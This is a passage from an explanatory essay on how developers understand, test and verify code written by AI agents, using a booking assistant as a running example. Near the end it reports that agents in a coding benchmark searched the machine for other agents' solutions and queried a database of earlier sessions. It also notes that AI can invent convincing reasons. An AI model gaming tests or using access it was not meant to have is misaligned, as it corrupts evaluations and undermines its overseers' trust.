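The requirement added about 16 minutes of building time per person, and ten more people fixed the bug with it than without it. That is about 43 extra minutes for each additional repair, which would be a small amount for a payment system but a lot for a demonstration that nobody will maintain. The groups were small, so the true difference in repair rates could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 63 percentage points.

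The main weakness is that the editor repeatedly prompted users about state updates and the planted bug was in a state update, so people in the third group had practised thinking about nearly the same problem. Of those who fixed it, 64% said the requirement was the only reason they knew where to look. A bug elsewhere, such as in the code that detects clashing timetables, would have been a fairer test of whether they understood the whole app.

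Sankaranarayanan also accepts that slowing people down may have helped by itself, and that experienced developers might gain nothing from the requirement. Developers at work could also easily get around it by asking another chatbot for the explanation, much as contributors to open-source projects gave their mentors AI-generated answers.

### A map of the project

A developer can explain each piece of code and still not know how the pieces fit together. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that draws a program as a diagram of up to about eight parts, each named after what it does, with arrows between them. The diagram highlights the parts a coding agent has just changed. Sixteen developers used an agent to add three features to a program that turns plain text into web pages. Half had the diagram, and the rest had only a chat window.

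All 16 finished every task and passed every test. They then answered questions about what they had built, and the diagram made little difference to their scores. The median was 6 out of 16 points with the diagram and 5.5 without it. A model graded the answers and no person checked its grades, so the exact scores may be too low or too high.

People with the diagram scored higher on questions about how parts relate (a median of 7.5 points out of 18, against 4) and lower on questions about where the code is (0.5 out of 5, against 2). Both gaps could be due to chance. People with the diagram could also look at it while answering, so some may have copied the relationships from it. The clearest difference was in speed. Each task built on the last, and people without the diagram took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while people with it took about the same time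 throughout.

The diagram didn't make developers check much more. The agent's changes updated it 19 times, and developers looked at an affected part before their next request after only nine of those updates. All eight developers said they had accepted some changes without really checking them. Because a model draws the diagram, a mistake in it could also give a developer a clear but false picture of the program.

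### Debuggers for agents

When Peter's assistant books the wrong city, he needs a different kind of help, because he has to find out what happened in that one run. Programmers normally do this with a debugger, which pauses a program so they can inspect its data. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts the idea to agents. It shows a run as two conversations side by side, one between the harness and the model and the other between the harness and its tools. A developer can pause the run, edit a prompt or a tool's reply, and continue from there. AgentStepper also saves a copy of the code after each action.

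Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates studied runs by three agents. Half used the debugger and half used ordinary logs. The two groups scored about the same on questions about what an agent had done, 67% with the debugger and 64% with logs. But when asked to find bugs in two harnesses, the debugger group succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the other group in 2 of 12.

Hutter and Pradel call this difference statistically significant. That seems too strong, since for each bug the comparison was three people out of five against one out of six, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The debugger might still have helped, for a convincing reason. In one run, a tool reported success without changing the code. The log contained only the success message, while the debugger also showed that the code was unchanged.

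Builders who use several agents have further problems. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, interviewed 12 people at a multinational company who worked with such systems, most of them developers. They complained that:

- the tools took a long time to learn, with one person estimating a week
- agents carried on after something had clearly gone wrong
- they couldn't interrupt a run, so one person sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix
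- judging the output often took an expert in the subject, such as search marketing

The researchers built a tool that turns logs into a flowchart, lets people comment on each agent's work, and has a model judge whether each step met its goal. As with failure attribution, the model's judgement is only a suggestion. Eight people used the tool to improve two deliberately faulty systems. They rated it above raw logs combined with a commercial monitoring tool, and liked the flowchart best. The study collected only their opinions, and the researchers plan in later work to measure how quickly and accurately people find errors.

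### Advice that still needs testing

Developers recommend many other practices, which Tavantzis and colleagues collected but did not test. Sankaranarayanan's experiment gives some support to one of them, never shipping code that nobody on the team can explain. Some developers have set up their agents to quiz them before saving a change.

Another common rule is to keep changes small. One practitioner never generates more code than they can review in a sitting. If Peter reads 400 lines an hour and can concentrate for two hours, a 3,000-line harness would take him four sittings. Working this way would probably help him learn the code, but he would lose much of the speed he wanted from the agent, and nobody has measured whether the added understanding is worth the lost time.

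Practitioners also suggest recording each change's purpose, the reasons for the approach, the known unusual cases and the rejected alternatives. This is the most promising of the untested ideas for intent debt. Peter could write a line saying that the hotel requires payment within twenty minutes in seconds. But Naur's compiler team had long design documents and still failed to grasp the design, so writing reasons down doesn't guarantee that the next person will use them.

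Some practitioners recommend retyping the agent's code to build a mental model through "muscle memory", but retyping didn't seem to help in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. It may work better when two developers discuss the code as they type, as another practitioner advises, though the benefit would probably come mostly from the discussion.

### Can the agent understand the code instead?

If a coding agent understood the harness well enough, Peter could ask it whenever he needed to know something. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) tested how well agents understand code in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*. (Balepur also led the tic-tac-toe experiment.) They generated 6,840 editing tasks, such as deleting functions that a program never uses or passing a new value through a chain of functions. Then they made the tasks larger, with up to 200 functions to edit or search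 through.

Models without tools got worse as the tasks grew. Six agents, running models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, stayed close to perfect on most tasks, largely by writing small scripts and running text searches so they didn't have to keep track of the whole program. The exception was following lists of instructions, where every agent but Opus 4.7 did worse once the list reached 200 instructions.

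The researchers then designed a task that is hard to automate with a script. Each agent received two classes, or bundles of related code, that did mostly the same calculations but were written differently, for example with different variable names or with 3a expressed as a + a + a. The agent had to move everything the two classes had in common into one shared place, leaving in each only the lines that calculated something different.

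Accuracy fell sharply as the classes grew from 5 lines to 200. Opus 4.7 could handle 50 lines but had trouble at 200. On larger tasks, the agents did far more reading and analysis but still little editing. Leaving variable names unchanged raised accuracy more than removing any other disguise, which suggests the agents relied heavily on names to work out what code does.

Despite these failures, the program still behaved correctly after the agent's changes in more than 90% of cases. The agent's usual mistake was to leave duplicate code because it hadn't recognised that two pieces were equivalent. But duplicates can cause trouble later. Suppose Peter's harness checks the country in one place for hotels and in another for trains, and the agent doesn't notice that the two checks do the same job. When he asks it to fix the check, it may fix only one of them.

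Balepur and colleagues also studied agents working on real software issues. The number of reading and analysis steps predicted failure slightly better than the number of lines edited, with correlations of −0.20 and −0.16 with success. Both correlations are weak, accounting for about 4% and 2.5% of the variation in success. Harder issues probably lead to both more reading and more failures, so the invented tasks are better evidence that understanding itself is the obstacle.

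Giving an agent better tools may not be enough if it rarely uses them. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents with a tool that could list which functions call which others and what a change would affect. The agents mostly used it to read source code, and at most about 7% of their queries were about these relationships. They may have worked out some of them from the code. Still, Littman's more successful programmers learned such relationships before changing a program.

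Newer models can probably manage larger classes than the ones in these tests. For a harness of a few thousand lines, an agent may already be a better source than Peter's memory, though he would still need a way to tell when the agent is wrong.

### Why a fluent explanation can be wrong

An agent can read the code before explaining it, which usually helps, but nothing checks the explanation against what the program does, so a wrong explanation can be as clear and confident as a right one.

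Misleading names are one likely cause of errors. If a function called "cancel unpaid bookings" also cancels bookings whose payment is still being processed, an agent that relies on the name could describe what the author meant the function to do rather than what it does. False records are another likely cause. An agent asked to summarise the run in Hutter and Pradel's test could accurately report the success message, and Peter would wrongly believe that the change had been made.

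Peter can test many explanations by turning them into predictions. If the agent says that the harness refunds a payment that arrives after twenty minutes, he can make a late payment in a test account and see whether the money comes back. He doesn't need to read the code, and each correct prediction gives him some reason to trust that part of the explanation.

This doesn't work when nobody recorded the reason for a choice, such as the twenty-minute limit. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that AI may make up a convincing reason, and thinks this does more harm than an honest "I don't know". A team that believes the invented reason may stop looking for the real one, or keep a limit that nobody needs.

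### How much a clean test proves

Peter could give up on explanations and just measure how often the assistant fails. Suppose he runs n test bookings and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

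This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong bookings per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

So Peter's 200 clean bookings are compatible with 150 failed bookings in every 10,000. One failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs. If he then edits the prompt, he should start counting again because he has a new system. He also shouldn't keep editing and retesting until he gets a clean result. If the true failure rate is 1% and his edits don't change it, he has about an even chance of getting at least one clean set of 300 within 14 attempts.

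The calculation holds only if the test bookings resemble the bookings customers will make. Suppose one request in 200 names an ambiguous city, and the assistant gets all of those wrong. A random sample of 300 requests has a 22% chance of containing none of them, and if Peter makes up the requests himself, he may never think of one. He could run a separate test of 300 bookings for cities that share a name, but he would learn only about San José and similar cases, not about other problems he hasn't thought of.

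Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. If Peter tries 30 conversations ten times each, and failures depend mostly on what the customer asks, he has closer to 30 independent runs than 300. The bound is then about 10%. Because his supplier can change the model without telling him, he also needs to keep testing after the launch, preferably on a sample of real conversations whose correct outcome somebody has checked.

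### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification means writing a precise statement of what a program must do, called a specification, and proving mathematically that the program satisfies it. The proof can cover all possible inputs, not just the ones tested. Formal verification has historically taken experts years. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

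Language models have made the proofs much less work to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

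The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, far more than anyone could test one by one. There are about 10^24 possible inputs that are ten bytes long, and a computer trying a million a second would need some 38 billion years to get through them.

No person has to read these proofs, because a small program called a proof checker goes through every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. Smith (2026) reports 180 million lines of them in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 225 working years to read them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are an ideal job for language models because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects it and the model tries again. A builder can therefore trust the result without trusting the model or understanding the proof.

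The proofs are fairly narrow in scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs, each of which uses a library in a particular way. Each proof shows that the compiled program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It applies to a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, and of the Linux operating system. A version compiled for another processor is a different program and needs its own proof.

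A library could also satisfy all of this and give wrong answers. The proof still holds if the library converts 3 April to 4 March without crashing, or if a harness runs without crashing but books a room in California for somebody going to Costa Rica.

Somebody therefore has to understand the specification, even if nobody understands the proof. A few experts can write a specification like "doesn't crash" once and apply it to many programs. Theorem's *lf-lean* makes a similar argument about translating programs from one formal language to another. Once people define what counts as a correct translation, computers can check any number of translations against that definition. This works because every translation has the same goal. No other company has exactly Peter's rules about refunds and unpaid bookings, so a specification of those rules can't be reused in the same way.

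Peter could get a proof that his harness never pays for a hotel unless the hotel's country matches the one the customer confirmed. The proof could allow for any output from the model, so it would still hold if the model changed. The compiler comparison fits this better than it fits an ordinary request to a coding agent, because the requirement has an exact meaning.

Peter would have to read that requirement carefully. Suppose the agent instead proves that the countries match "whenever the booking record includes a confirmed country", and the harness never saves one. A proof checker would accept the statement because it is true of every booking, but it would protect nobody. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, can automate much of the proof, but its developers say that writing the extra statements it often needs takes a knowledge of logic that most programmers lack. They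 have built a tool that uses language models to write those statements. A model can help write the specification too, but Peter has to decide whether it matches what he wants.

### Limiting the damage

Nobody can prove that the model will understand what a customer means by "San José". But the harm Peter's assistant does depends on how serious its mistakes are as well as how often it makes them, and he can often make them less serious without knowing what causes them.

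Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 bookings, 1.5% of them are wrong, and each wrong one costs Peter €400. He loses €60,000. If he allows only rooms that customers can cancel free of charge, and customers notice and cancel four-fifths of the wrong bookings, his loss falls to €12,000. To lower the bound on his losses as much by testing alone, he would need 1,000 clean runs instead of 200. Cancellable rooms may cost a little more, but they also protect him against mistakes he never thought to test for.

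Reversible changes help in the same way during development. Practitioners recommend small, self-contained changes partly because a team can undo one without losing the others. AgentStepper saves the code on a separate branch after every action, so a developer can return to the last version that worked without knowing what the agent did afterwards.

Permissions work best for preventing actions that no one can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending a customer's details to a stranger. They also work even if no one foresaw the behaviour they prevent. During their tests, Balepur and colleagues found that some agents had searched the computer for other agents' solutions, but file permissions stopped them from opening those solutions.

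But all the agents could use one shared folder for temporary files, and in 72 of roughly 43,000 runs, agents searched a database of earlier sessions. The researchers repeated some of the tests with each agent in its own isolated environment and no access to that database, and got similar results. As with the forgotten token at PocketOS, a restriction protects only what it covers, so somebody has to know what an agent can reach, which is much less to learn than how the agent works. For Peter, it might be a one-page list of the accounts, files and payment methods available to his assistant.

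Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it in time. A 48-hour free cancellation period helps a customer who reads the confirmation email that evening, but not one who discovers the mistake at the airport three months later. Peter should therefore put the country in large letters at the top of the email.
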